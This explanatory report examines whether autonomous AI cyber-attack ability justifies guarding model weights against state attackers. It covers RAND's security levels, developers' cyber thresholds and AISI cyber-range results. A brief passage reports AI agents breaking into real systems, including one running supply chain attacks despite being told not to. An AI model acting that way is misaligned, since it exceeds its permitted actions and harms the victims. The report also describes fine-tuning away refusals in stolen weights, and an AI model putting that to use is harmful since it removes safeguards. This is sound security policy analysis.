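# Autonomous cyber offense as a reason to protect AI model weights against states

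## Model weights, security levels and capability triggers

A large AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude, is essentially a large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well and follows instructions, and the finished file holds most of what the developer's spending on data, chips and research produced. Anyone with a copy of the weights, enough chips and some engineering skill can run the model without the developer. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, but they still fit on a few ordinary disk drives.

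Developers have always had a commercial reason to keep model weights from competitors. Models that can carry out long stretches of a computer intrusion without human direction add a second reason, because a foreign state or criminal group could steal one and use it to attack hospitals, banks or ministries. People in the field disagree about whether that danger alone justifies protecting the weights against state intelligence services. Such protection is slow to build and hinders research.

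### A stolen copy and a paid account

A paying customer has no access to the weights. The customer sends text to the developer's servers, where the model runs, and gets text back. Every request passes through machines the developer controls, so the developer can monitor it, block it or cut the customer off.

None of this applies to a copy on the thief's own machines. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as breaking into a company's network, but the effects of that training are stored in the weights. A thief can undo them by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on examples in which it complies. This costs a tiny fraction of what the original training did. Sella Nevo, who led the best-known study of weight theft, said in an interview (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*) that "we know you can fine-tune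 those away". He added that monitoring no longer helps either, since the developer can't see what a model does when it runs elsewhere.

A developer can close an attacker's account, but it cannot take back a copy of a model's weights. RAND (2024), an American non-profit research organization, counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Its references point to a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

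The thief also avoids the cost of training. In 2024, Nevo cited estimates that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while producing a thousand tokens (about 750 words) with an already trained model cost less than half a cent. Newer models have since overtaken those two, and an agent that works on a network for days produces far more tokens than a short answer does.

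Stealing the weights is only one way to obtain a developer's work. In distillation, a rival trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one, which copies some of its abilities without taking any file. Townsend (2026) reports in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* that the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US civilian cyber-defense agency CISA say China-based AI companies are doing this to American models. Distillation works through user accounts, so stronger security around the weights does little to stop it. A spy could also steal the methods instead of the model. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that a stolen training recipe is useful only to an actor with the chips, data and engineers to follow it, while a thief with the weights has the finished product. Some developers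 also publish their weights for anyone to download, so guarding a particular copy of such a model would be pointless.

### RAND's attackers and RAND's levels

Companies and policymakers mostly discuss weight security in terms taken from the RAND study *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024). The study draws on the record of past attacks and on interviews with about thirty people from government, the security industry and AI companies. It lists 38 ways of getting at a model's weights, in nine categories. These include exploiting software flaws, using stolen passwords, bribing people, planting a spy among job applicants, tampering with a supplier's equipment and, at the extreme, seizing the building by military force. A weakness on any one of these routes is usually enough to lose the weights, so a better firewall cannot make up for careless hiring.

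To work out who could use which route, the team graded attacks by the people, time and money behind them. The grades, called operational capacity, run from OC1 to OC5, and each has a matching security level, from SL1 to SL5.

| Attacker | People and time | Budget for the operation | Typical cases | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some training, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists | SL1 |
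| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Crime syndicates, industrial spies; also insiders with few resources but real access | SL3 |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, one year | Up to $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | SL4 |
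| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | The top-priority operations of the strongest states | SL5 |

The grades describe operations, so one state can appear in two rows. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each run an OC4 operation more than a hundred times a year, while OC5 covers only a handful of efforts. States also have advantages over gangs besides money and headcount. From OC4 upward, the attacker has legal cover at home, can intercept communications, and uses infrastructure built long before the operation began.

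An OC3 operation is defined as one roughly as capable as ten experienced professionals. If a model can do the work of several such people, a small group that runs it may belong one level higher than its headcount suggests. The model would not give that group the ability to wiretap communications or the support of a government.

The experts also estimated each grade of attacker's chance of success by each route. They gave an amateur at most a 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the software that companies use to train and run their models, and a top-priority operation by a leading state a better than 80 percent chance. These figures are rounded summaries of expert opinion and assume a victim at SL1, an ordinary technology company with off-the-shelf defenses. Success means a real step toward the weights, which other barriers may still protect. Nevo and colleagues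 also noted that the nature of this kind of attack could change very quickly.

#### What SL3, SL4 and SL5 ask of a company

A system at SL3 should "likely" stop crime syndicates and insiders. To reach this level, a company keeps the weights in a few central places, on machines reserved for work at least as sensitive, and nobody reads them directly. Researchers and customers use the model through a narrow software interface that accepts questions and returns answers. The company also runs a program to detect disloyal or compromised staff, hires an elite outside team to attack its systems with access to its designs and code, and builds two independent layers of defense so that one failure does not expose the weights.

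Nevo explained the ban on direct reading with a calculation. If 50 employees can copy the weights, and the company is 98 percent sure that each of them won't leak them, the chance that nobody leaks is 0.98 to the power of 50, a little over a third, assuming the doubts are independent. He doubted that any chief executive could name 50 people who deserve even that much confidence, given what the weights are worth.

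SL4 should likely stop most standard operations by leading state agencies. RAND assumes that such attackers hold many zero-days, software flaws unknown to anyone who could fix them, and may be years ahead of public knowledge. The company therefore moves critical jobs from software into hardware. One such measure is a physical cap on how fast data can leave the machines that store the weights. For example, a one-terabyte file would take about twelve days to pass through a channel limited to one megabyte per second, and more than three years at ten kilobytes per second, while a single written answer is only a few kilobytes. But a popular service sends out a great many answers at once, and RAND's experts argued heatedly about the idea. Some called it an extremely useful tool that places little burden on legitimate users, and others thought it both ineffective and very disruptive.

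Another SL4 measure is confidential computing, which keeps the weights encrypted except inside a protected part of the processor. Nearly all the experts wanted it, though in mid-2024 RAND considered it not yet ready for production. SL4 also includes occasional integrity tests for employees, vetting of investors, and a security team that has experience of intelligence agencies and can overrule other departments. The number of independent layers rises from two to four.

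For SL5 the number is eight, and RAND describes this level more cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority state operations. Except for copies in production use, the weights are kept on a network with no outside connection. Everyone who enters is supervised, and hardware and software come from inside the company or from an extremely reliable source. RAND wrote in 2024 that no one could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community.

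Since then the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security staff from the leading AI companies, has begun to write specifications for SL5. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) divides a company's isolated network into inner "weight enclaves", which hold the models and run only tested and signed code, and an outer part for research. Each enclave must sit in one building, and anything too large for its deliberately limited outgoing bandwidth must travel on encrypted physical media. Vestibules at the doors stop a second person from slipping in behind the first, and unescorted staff must be thoroughly vetted and work in pairs.

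In the same draft, Thiergart and colleagues concede that their rules may make it infeasible to spread training across several sites, as companies now want to do. They also find that the security features of current commercial AI chips are inadequate, and that private vetting may not be enough against an OC5 attacker. They aim to give companies the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, with full operation six months after the decision to adopt it.

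RAND's security levels are less exact than their numbering suggests. *Securing AI Model Weights* assigns no probability to the word "likely", a gap that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) noted when it graded a developer's promise of security "generally aligned with RAND SL 2". The experts agreed well on SL1 and SL2 but much less on the levels meant for states. Some thought the SL3 measures would already hold against every attacker, while others thought no system would seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Anyone who recommends SL4 or SL5 is assuming that both views are wrong, because the extra measures would be unnecessary under the first and futile under the second.

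### Triggers

RAND did not decide which models need which security level. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say their extension of the framework describes what an organization would need to do if it wanted to protect something against attackers of a given capability, which leaves others to supply the reason for wanting that protection.

Under if-then rules, developers test a model for some ability and commit in advance to extra safeguards if the model has it. The stated level of ability is called a capability threshold, and several companies have published thresholds for cyber attacks. The promised safeguard may not protect against theft. For example, a company might respond to a dangerous ability by filtering its customers' requests, which does not affect someone who holds the weights. Here, a trigger means a capability threshold whose safeguard is stronger protection of the weights. A hypothetical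 trigger would require a developer to hold a model's weights at SL4 if the model can break into a well-defended corporate network without human help.

Such a rule has a timing problem that filters do not, because a company can switch on a filter in days. RAND estimated that the measures needed against the most capable attackers might take about five years to develop and install, while a new model can pass a test that its predecessor failed months earlier. If the company starts building only when a model passes the test, the weights stay exposed for years unless the company keeps the model from running in the meantime. In practice, someone has to forecast the ability and begin the work before there is a test result.

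Nevo and colleagues write that the choice of security level also depends on whether the model's ability threatens national security or competitiveness, and on whether attackers can already get something comparable elsewhere. A trigger based on test results alone leaves out both considerations, and much of the dispute over cyber triggers is about them.

### The argument in six premises

The case for state-level security, meaning SL4 or SL5, on the ground of cyber ability alone runs as follows.

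1. **The model can carry out intrusions by itself.** It gets from first reconnaissance to its goal with no person directing the steps. A model that makes human hackers faster or more skilled has a different ability, expert assistance, and the people who use it still have to run the operation.

2. **Skilled labor holds some attackers back, and the model can replace it.** There are groups or states that would attack more often, or aim at harder targets, if they had more capable people. The shortage has to be one of skill. A group that lacks a motive, or a way to turn stolen data into money, gains little from tireless hackers.

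3. **Someone able to defeat SL3 would take the weights and use them or pass them on.** This is a claim about intentions as well as means. SL3 is the natural dividing line because it is the highest level not designed for state attackers, and because the leading companies are reportedly near it: Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* relays a Financial Times report, which Reuters could not verify, that puts both at or just below SL3.

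4. **Weights give attackers something an account does not.** The comparison is with what the same attacker could do through a paid or fraudulently opened account, where refusals, logs and the threat of closure still apply.

5. **The lead over open models and over defenders lasts long enough to do harm.** A stolen copy stays as it was on the day of the theft. Meanwhile other developers publish the weights of stronger models, and defenders use AI to find and close the flaws that the copy could exploit. In the interview, Luisa Rodriguez asked Nevo whether the arrival of better models limits the value of stolen ones. For economic competition he thought it might. If a model can be abused to do something terrible, he said, it hardly matters that its developer has a more capable one a few months later.

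6. **A stolen model makes the next theft easier.** The thief can turn the model on AI developers, including the one it came from, and go after newer weights.

The conclusion is that the developer of such a model should protect its weights at SL4 or SL5.

The argument needs all of its first five premises. If nobody who can defeat SL3 wants the weights, SL3 is enough. If an account is just as useful to an attacker as the weights, defenders should focus on monitoring accounts. If comparable open models appear within weeks, the thief gains very little for a lot of effort, and the same is true if the attackers who end up with the model already had enough skilled people. The argument can stand without premise 6, but if that premise is true, one theft can lead to others and cause more harm than a single stolen model could.

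None of the premises settles the choice between SL4 and SL5, which depends on whether some state would make the theft one of its few top-priority operations and whether SL5 is achievable when the model arrives.

State-level security also has other justifications. Thiergart and colleagues give as a primary use case for SL5 a company close to automating its own AI research, whose stolen weights would help a foreign state build better models quickly. A government might accept that reason and still doubt the cyber one. The six premises matter most for a model that is good at hacking but not yet at AI research, because then cyber ability alone has to justify the expense of that security.

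## Autonomous intrusion and expert assistance

The case for protecting model weights against states starts with models that carry out intrusions alone, while much of what developers publish about dangerous cyber ability concerns models that help people attack. Both abilities come from the same training, and companies often put them in the same sentence of their rules. But different people would gain most from a stolen copy in each case.

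In an autonomous intrusion, a person still starts the attack and gives the model a target, such as a rival's customer database. The model then decides what to examine, which weakness to try and what to do when an attempt fails.

In expert assistance, people run the operation, and it stops when they do. The model may write code that would have taken them a day or explain a system they have never seen. The users can be professionals or beginners.

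*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, describes different experiments for measuring the two abilities. To measure assistance, researchers can run a controlled trial in which some people attempt security tasks with the model and others use ordinary resources such as a search engine. The difference between the groups' results is called the uplift. To measure autonomy, researchers test the model on its own in an isolated environment. It may face a "capture the flag" challenge, where it has to recover a hidden string of text, or a cyber range, a simulated network it has to work its way through. Results from one kind of experiment are weak evidence about the other ability, because a model could fail every hard challenge on its own and still save a professional half a week's work.

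### Four properties behind one phrase

The claim that a model can "hack autonomously" can refer to four separate properties, and a model may have one without the others.

Autonomy in its plainest and oldest sense is freedom from human direction. The Morris worm spread across the early internet in 1988 without anyone directing it, but it followed fixed instructions and could affect only machines with the weaknesses its author had in mind. Language models are new in that they can change their plan when an attempt fails. Knowing only that an attack runs without human direction doesn't help a defender work out which networks are in danger.

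A target is hardened if its owner patches it, monitors it and follows good security practice. Many real networks have none of these protections. The Frontier Model Forum found that several developers mention well-protected targets in their rules, but that there is limited consensus on what counts as best practice. Two companies that both write "hardened" may therefore have quite different networks in mind.

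Use of unknown flaws means finding and exploiting zero-days. Patching closes known holes, so an attacker facing a fully patched network needs a zero-day or another way in, such as a stolen password or a deceived employee. Finding zero-days is a separate skill from breaking into networks. Security researchers have long found unknown flaws without entering anyone's network, using programs that feed malformed input to software until it crashes. Similarly, a model might be excellent at finding flaws in source code and still be unable to navigate a company's systems.

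In December 2025 OpenAI said that its recent models could work alone for longer. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), this paved the way for brute force attacks, in which the attacker tries possibilities until one works. Staying inside a network while a security team is looking for the intruder takes restraint as well as stamina, because every failed attempt may raise an alarm. Cyber ranges usually have no defenders, as the Frontier Model Forum points out, so a model that works through one for days has not shown that it could hide from a security team.

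Different attackers need different combinations of the four properties. A gang that wants to extort money from a clinic with unpatched computers could use a model with only one of them, the ability to work without human direction. An intelligence service that wants a year of undetected access to a defense ministry, without human operators, would probably need a model with all four.

### How developers word their thresholds

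The Frontier Model Forum compared the cyber thresholds that six large developers had published by January 2026. It found that they had converged on two ideas: significant help to people with limited expertise, and attacks that a system carries out from end to end without human intervention. These correspond roughly to expert assistance and autonomous intrusion. The individual thresholds don't fit the two ideas as neatly, and Meta and Anthropic have since rewritten theirs.

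#### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) comes closest to defining autonomy. A model reaches the High level if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for example by running attacks from start to finish on "reasonably hardened targets" or by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws that are useful in real operations. It reaches the Critical level if it can develop working zero-day exploits in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and execute novel attacks on hardened targets "given only a high level desired goal".

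Whether a model removes "bottlenecks" depends on attackers as well as the model, since it can only remove a shortage that exists. Each level can also be met in more than one way. A model could reach High by finding and exploiting software flaws, without ever having carried an attack through a network from entry to goal.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on an online forum, objects to the High level on the grounds that AI may "massively boost humans" well before it automates anything, and that this would already be frightening. On a literal reading, the objection is right. A model that made every professional hacker five times as productive but still needed one at the keyboard would fall short of High unless it also automated the work on vulnerabilities. In practice people read the threshold more loosely, so that it includes expert assistance. Just Security's *When AI Runs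 the Operations*, discussing GPT-5.3-Codex, the first OpenAI model at that level, describes High as covering a model that could "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions.

OpenAI announced in August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out Critical-level cyber abilities in Astra, a model then in preparation. It classified Astra at that level in September.

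#### Meta

In January 2026, the entry for Meta's first cyber outcome described the automated, end-to-end compromise of a corporate-scale network protected according to best practice, with all patches installed and more than a password needed to log in. Meta replaced that text on April 8, as it announced in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026).

The second version, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, defines the outcome Cyber 1 as an attack that causes large-scale casualties or significant financial loss, where the model substantially lowers the barrier to the attack or its cost. An attack can qualify even if the victim's security is only typical for its kind. The framework now lists autonomous operations as one of several example abilities that could lead to this outcome, along with targeted phishing on a massive scale and malware that adapts to avoid detection.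 So Meta will count a model that makes attacks much cheaper for humans to carry out, even if the model cannot complete an intrusion alone.

Cyber 2 also uses the word "automated", and covers the discovery and reliable exploitation of critical zero-days in popular software. Unlike the other developers, Meta specifies how hard the flaws would be to find, which is a month or more, on average, for expert human teams. Cyber 3 is about fraud.

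Meta also limits its framework to outcomes that attackers could not achieve with existing tools "but without access to general-purpose AI". Because the baseline is a world without such models, a model can cross the framework's threshold even when anyone can download an equally good one. In that case, stealing the model would give the thief no new capability.

#### Anthropic

Anthropic's older wording covered the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". Its examples included new zero-day exploit chains, complex malware and hard-to-detect network intrusions. A model could meet this description either by assisting human attackers or by carrying out attacks autonomously.

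Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, does not include cyber attacks in its table of thresholds. The table's four rows cover known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research in key fields. Anthropic covers cyber offense separately in its Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025 to comply with a California transparency law.

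#### Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon

In January 2026, these three companies' thresholds described help that models give to people. Google DeepMind's, the shortest, applied to a model that provides "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". It did not specify whom the model helps or what the attacks target.

Amazon describes the attacker as a moderately skilled person with roughly an undergraduate's understanding of offensive cyber work. A model meets Amazon's criterion if it gives that person material uplift, beyond other publicly available research or tools, in discovering new, high-value vulnerabilities and automating their exploitation. In this definition, a person does the automating with the model's help.

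Microsoft has four levels, from Low to Critical. At Low, the model can only gather and explain public information. At High, it meaningfully helps people of low to medium skill mount highly disruptive or destructive attacks. At Critical, it either helps a low-skilled person exploit major vulnerabilities or enables "a well-resourced and expert actor" to carry out novel strategies against hardened targets.

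The table sorts the main thresholds by the four properties. It uses the April 2026 text for Meta and the January 2026 wording for the others.

| Threshold | Autonomy or help to people | Target | Unknown flaws | Lasting under a defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High | Autonomy, of a whole operation or of work on vulnerabilities | Reasonably hardened | Not required | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI Critical | Autonomy | Hardened | Required in one of two routes | Not mentioned |
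| Meta Cyber 1 | Either | Typical security for its kind | Not mentioned | Only in examples of abilities |
| Meta Cyber 2 | Autonomy, for one stage of an attack | Popular software | Required | Not mentioned |
| Anthropic, older text | Either | Not specified | An example | An example |
| Google DeepMind | Help | Not specified | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Microsoft High | Help | Includes critical infrastructure | An example | Not mentioned |
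| Microsoft Critical | Help | Hardened, in the expert's case | Not required | Not mentioned |
| Amazon | Help, including help to automate | Not specified | Required | Not mentioned |

The last column is nearly empty. None of the six companies made the ability to keep operating against a security team a condition, although that ability is most of the difference between a long espionage campaign and a quick break-in.

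Much also depends on how developers interpret terms such as "sufficient" and "reasonably hardened". SaferAI graded twelve developers in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, and all of them scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept, partly because their thresholds used words like "severe" without a measurable condition. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents the companies, concedes that developers have to use their own judgment about what counts as "significant" help.

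#### The attackers the thresholds leave out

Most thresholds that mention an attacker describe a weak one. The Frontier Model Forum says the frameworks generally do not discuss what highly skilled, well-resourced groups might do with these tools, although such groups may be able to cause the most harm. It suggests that these groups might matter less because they may get less immediate value from a model and may pay more attention to international norms. The second reason is doubtful as a general rule, since state groups attack hospitals and steal money when it suits them.

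Microsoft and Meta are partial exceptions. Microsoft's Critical level includes an expert actor, and Meta writes that it took state actors into account and that its scenarios distinguish between high and low skill.

The gap is serious for weight security because a beginner who wants a model's help would open an account, and could not steal weights held at SL3. Thresholds about beginners therefore give a reason to control accounts, but they justify protecting weights against states only if a more capable thief would pass the weights on to beginners.

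### A stricter definition

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, has proposed the term "highly autonomous cyber-capable agent" for systems at the far end of the scale. The Just Security article, written by people behind the Institute's 2026 report, defines such an agent as a system that independently conducts end-to-end campaigns at the level of the most sophisticated criminal groups and of state hackers. At a minimum, it can do what now takes a team of experienced hackers several months and a million dollars or more, which is about RAND's OC3.

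The Institute chose that floor because it marks the shift from opportunistic attacks to sustained campaigns with strategic effects. Just Security's example of such a campaign is the breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, discovered in 2015. Chinese intelligence spent months inside federal networks and copied the security clearance files of millions of government employees and contractors.

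This is a much higher bar than OpenAI's High level. Finding zero-days on request is not enough to meet it, and neither is breaking into a company in an afternoon and being removed the next day. The definition includes two of the four properties, duration and freedom from direction, and a campaign at that level would normally face competent defenders. It need not exploit unknown flaws, since good hackers often do without them. The paper describes most systems as largely assistive until recently. It extrapolates from current trends, while acknowledging their limits, to suggest that agents of this kind could be technically feasible before the end of the decade.

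Waiting until a model meets the definition before protecting weights would be too late, because RAND expected the strongest protection to take years. The premise that a model can intrude by itself also requires much less capability than the definition does. A model that could break into one poorly secured hospital after another without human help would satisfy the premise but fall far short of the Institute's minimum.

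### Multiplying people and replacing them

Two hypothetical groups illustrate why the distinction matters for theft. One has 3 skilled hackers, the other has 300, and both obtain the same model.

Suppose first that the model only assists, and that it doubles what each skilled person gets done. The group of 3 now does the work of 6, and the group of 300 does the work of 600. The larger group gains a hundred times as much capacity from the same weights, while a group with no skilled people gains none.

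Now suppose the model works alone, one running copy does the work of one skilled hacker, and each group has the chips to run 100 copies. The group of 3 can then do the work of 103 people, and the group of 300 can do the work of 400.

| | No model | Assistance doubles each person's output | 100 copies, each worth one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group of 3 | 3 | 6 | 103 |
| Group of 300 | 300 | 600 | 400 |
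| Small group as a share of large | 1% | 1% | 26% |

The copies shrink the larger group's lead from a hundredfold to about fourfold. The remaining lead comes from headcount, since both groups run the same number of copies, but access to chips can now widen or narrow it. If the larger group could run 1,000 copies, it would do the work of 1,300 people and the smaller group's share would fall to 8 percent. Autonomy therefore gives an advantage to groups with money or hardware, whereas assistance helps people who are already skilled.

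These calculations somewhat overstate what the copies can do. A hundred copies of one model may all get stuck at the same point on the same network, whereas a hundred people would have different ideas. Somebody also has to choose targets and use the results, and that work grows with the number of successful intrusions.

One objection is that most company thresholds assume beginners gain the most from help. They may gain the most in proportion. If a model lifts a beginner from a tenth of a professional's output to half, three beginners go from 0.3 to 1.5, a fivefold gain, whereas the professionals' output only doubled. But the three beginners together still produce less than two unaided professionals. The total could become large only with a great many beginners, and the Frontier Model Forum lists as an open question how to weigh many slightly better novices against one group capable of a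 very large attack. Those novices would mostly use accounts or open-weight models, so their gains do little to support the case for keeping the weights from states.

Expert assistance and autonomous intrusion are both reasons to secure model weights, but the two arguments have different weaknesses. Assistance helps a large, skilled service most, and such a service could defeat SL3 and do harm without passing the weights on. But it could already attack whom it wished, and a skeptic can reply that it could have had much of the same help from an account under a false name. Autonomy changes who can do harm much more, because a stolen copy can turn a small group with money into a large one. That small group can't steal the weights itself, however, so the argument depends on a stronger thief selling them, leaking them or giving them to an ally. A state with plenty of money and few hackers falls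 between these cases, since it could both pay for a theft and use the stolen model.

Expert assistance also looks less dangerous when it comes through an account. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* rates cyber misuse as relatively low in stakes, at least for models served through the developer's own interface, because the developer can withdraw a model that people are clearly misusing. It also expects small-scale misuse to be noticed before large-scale misuse. Neither reassurance applies to a stolen copy running on a thief's machines, whether the model can carry out intrusions autonomously or provide expert assistance.

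### Hard cases

#### A person approves the key steps

Many operations will fall between the two definitions, with a model doing most of the work while people approve the important decisions. People's time still limits how many operations such a group can run. If the model takes over a share *a* of the skilled hours in each operation, the same people can run 1/(1 − *a*) times as many operations, which is 5 times as many at 80 percent, 10 times at 90 percent, and 100 times at 99 percent.

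If a model does 90 percent of the work, a group of 3 can therefore match 30 people, and a group of 300 can match 3,000. The larger group keeps its hundredfold lead as long as some skilled work remains for people and chips are not the limit. The number of people stops mattering only when the model does all the work, and chips then become the limit.

Just Security reports that AI automated 80 to 90 percent of the Chinese espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. If that figure counted skilled hours, each person could run 5 to 10 times as many operations. But it may well count steps, and the gain would be smaller if the steps left to people were the slow ones.

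Whether a person approves a step matters less than whether the approval takes skill. If the person notices that the model's plan would set off an alarm and sends it back, the operation still depends on an expert, and the model is assisting. If anyone could click "yes", the person only adds delay, and the model is effectively autonomous. An outsider who knows only that a human was "in the loop" can't tell these cases apart.

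#### The model succeeds only against undefended networks

A model that can take over networks by itself, but only poorly secured ones, is autonomous by the definition used here but lacks the other three properties. It would not meet OpenAI's end-to-end criterion for High, because its targets are not reasonably hardened. It could meet Meta's criterion if such poor security is typical for that kind of victim and the damage is large enough.

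Meta's reading is closer to how harm happens. Just Security names regional utilities and healthcare providers among the institutions that already struggle to keep up with current best practice, and an attacker running many copies of a model could attack a whole sector at once. But this is a weaker reason to protect weights from theft than the harm suggests. Open-weight models will learn to enter easy networks before harder ones, so the period in which only a stolen model can enter them is likely to be short.

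#### Beam

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows how hard it is to apply the distinction to test results. Before releasing its open-weight model Beam, the AI company Reflection rated the model's cyber risk as "Limited", using 50 capture-the-flag challenges from the security evaluation firm Irregular. Forty challenges tested single skills, and ten were long, multistage scenarios. Beam worked without human involvement, issuing up to 1,000 commands per challenge, and a challenge counted as solved only if Beam produced the exact flag.

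Beam solved 9 of the 14 easy challenges, about half of the 21 medium ones and some of the 14 hard ones, but failed the only expert one. The long scenarios remained mostly unsolved. Reflection concluded that the results fit "a capable assistant for standard, known-pattern exploitation", not an autonomous operator that could complete a difficult, multi-step intrusion.

The negative half of that conclusion is reasonable. Reflection admits that it did not tune the scaffold, the software around the model, for cyber tasks and that a better one could raise the scores substantially. It argues that the drop between medium and hard challenges is too steep for a better scaffold to change the conclusion, a judgment that an attacker with time to build one might test. The company also says Beam handles routine exploitation "reliably", which is generous for 9 out of 14, especially as most of the models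 it compared solved all or nearly all of the easy challenges.

The test doesn't show that Beam is a "capable assistant". No person took part, so it didn't measure how much faster or better someone would work with Beam, as a controlled trial could have. It measured freedom from human direction, and Reflection says the suite did not cover persistence, the discovery of new vulnerabilities at scale, or operations against hardened real-world targets, which match the other three properties almost word for word.

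Developers will be tempted to repeat this step because "assistant" sounds like the lower rating, one given to a model that fails at autonomy. An assistant is the lesser danger in the hands of a small group, but an intelligence service with hundreds of skilled people may gain more from a good assistant than from a mediocre autonomous agent. A test without a human operator cannot detect that. A state would not need to steal Beam's weights, because Reflection has published them.

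## How much of an attack current models complete on their own

Most public measurements of autonomous intrusion come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, often before their release. It uses capture-the-flag challenges, which each test one or two skills, and cyber ranges, which require a model to link dozens of steps. The ranges are therefore a much closer test of the first premise.

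The ranges have become the main evidence because the short challenges no longer distinguish strong models very well. Before April 2025, no model could complete an expert-level challenge. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

### A weakly defended network

AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a small corporate network in 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates the attack would take a person about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and gets no human help. It can use up to 100 million tokens, roughly 75 million words.

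Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. In April 2026 Mythos Preview averaged 22 and became the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts, which implies that the other seven averaged about 18 steps. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10.

With only ten attempts, the jump from 3 to 6 could be partly luck. A model with a constant 45 percent chance of finishing would finish three or fewer about a quarter of the time, and six or more about as often. In a long chain, small gains in reliability at each step also produce large gains in finished attacks. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, raising the success rate at each step from 96.3 to 98.4 percent would raise the share of finished runs from 30 to 60 percent.

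Later results make luck a less likely explanation. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a joint British and American assessment from July, in which the leading American models averaged 28.5 steps. The strongest finished six or seven times in ten, and an open-weight model finished once in ten.

AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, includes operational technology, the computers that run industrial equipment. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April, but it got stuck in the office part of the network, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems. The later version completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

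Both ranges are easier to attack than a real company with a competent security team. AISI left out active defenders and much of the usual defensive software, and it did not penalize models for actions that would set off an alarm. It also built a guaranteed route to the goal into The Last Ones. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks once someone had given it access.

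That last condition matters less than it may seem to, because a criminal who has bought an employee's stolen password starts from much the same place. Models have also got into real systems from outside, usually by accident. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes several cases, including Claude models that entered three organizations' systems during a misconfigured test, an OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal, and the agents that breached the AI platform Hugging Face in July. We can't calculate a success rate from these cases because nobody has published how many similar attempts failed. Little is also known about how well the victims had protected themselves.

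### How fast the length of tasks grows

A range scores a model on one network. To track progress over time, AISI also calculates a model's cyber time horizon, which is the length of task it would complete with a given reliability, here 80 percent. Task length is measured by how long a human expert would take. The tasks are short and self-contained, and the model has to find and exploit a weakness in each. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of them and used expert estimates for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

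In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, which would multiply it by 2.8 in a year. In February 2026 AISI revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, which would multiply the horizon by 5.9 in a year.

Other groups have found similar rates. AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from the software-engineering results of METR, a research non-profit. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024 for offensive cyber tasks. Lyptus also tested ten professional security experts for comparison. It put the horizon of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex at about three hours, but at 50 percent reliability, so that figure can't be compared with AISI's 16 minutes.

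Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both of AISI's trends. Growth from 16 minutes to eight hours would take more than three years on the slower trend and almost two on the faster one. About seven months after Sonnet 4.5's release, Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five of the six on every attempt, and solved the sixth once AISI removed the token limit.

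It is hard to estimate a new doubling time from these two results. The longest task in the set takes an expert 12 hours, only six take eight hours or more, and few people have been timed on those six. When a model solves every task, the results don't show whether its time horizon is 15 hours or 100. AISI wrote that it was unclear whether the two models were an isolated break from the trend or the start of a faster trend.

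The horizon is also measured on self-contained tasks, in which nothing reacts to the model and a mistake only wastes time. A horizon of many hours therefore suggests that the model has the technical skill for a long attack and can keep working through one, but it is weak evidence that the model could succeed against people trying to stop it.

### A hardened network with nobody watching

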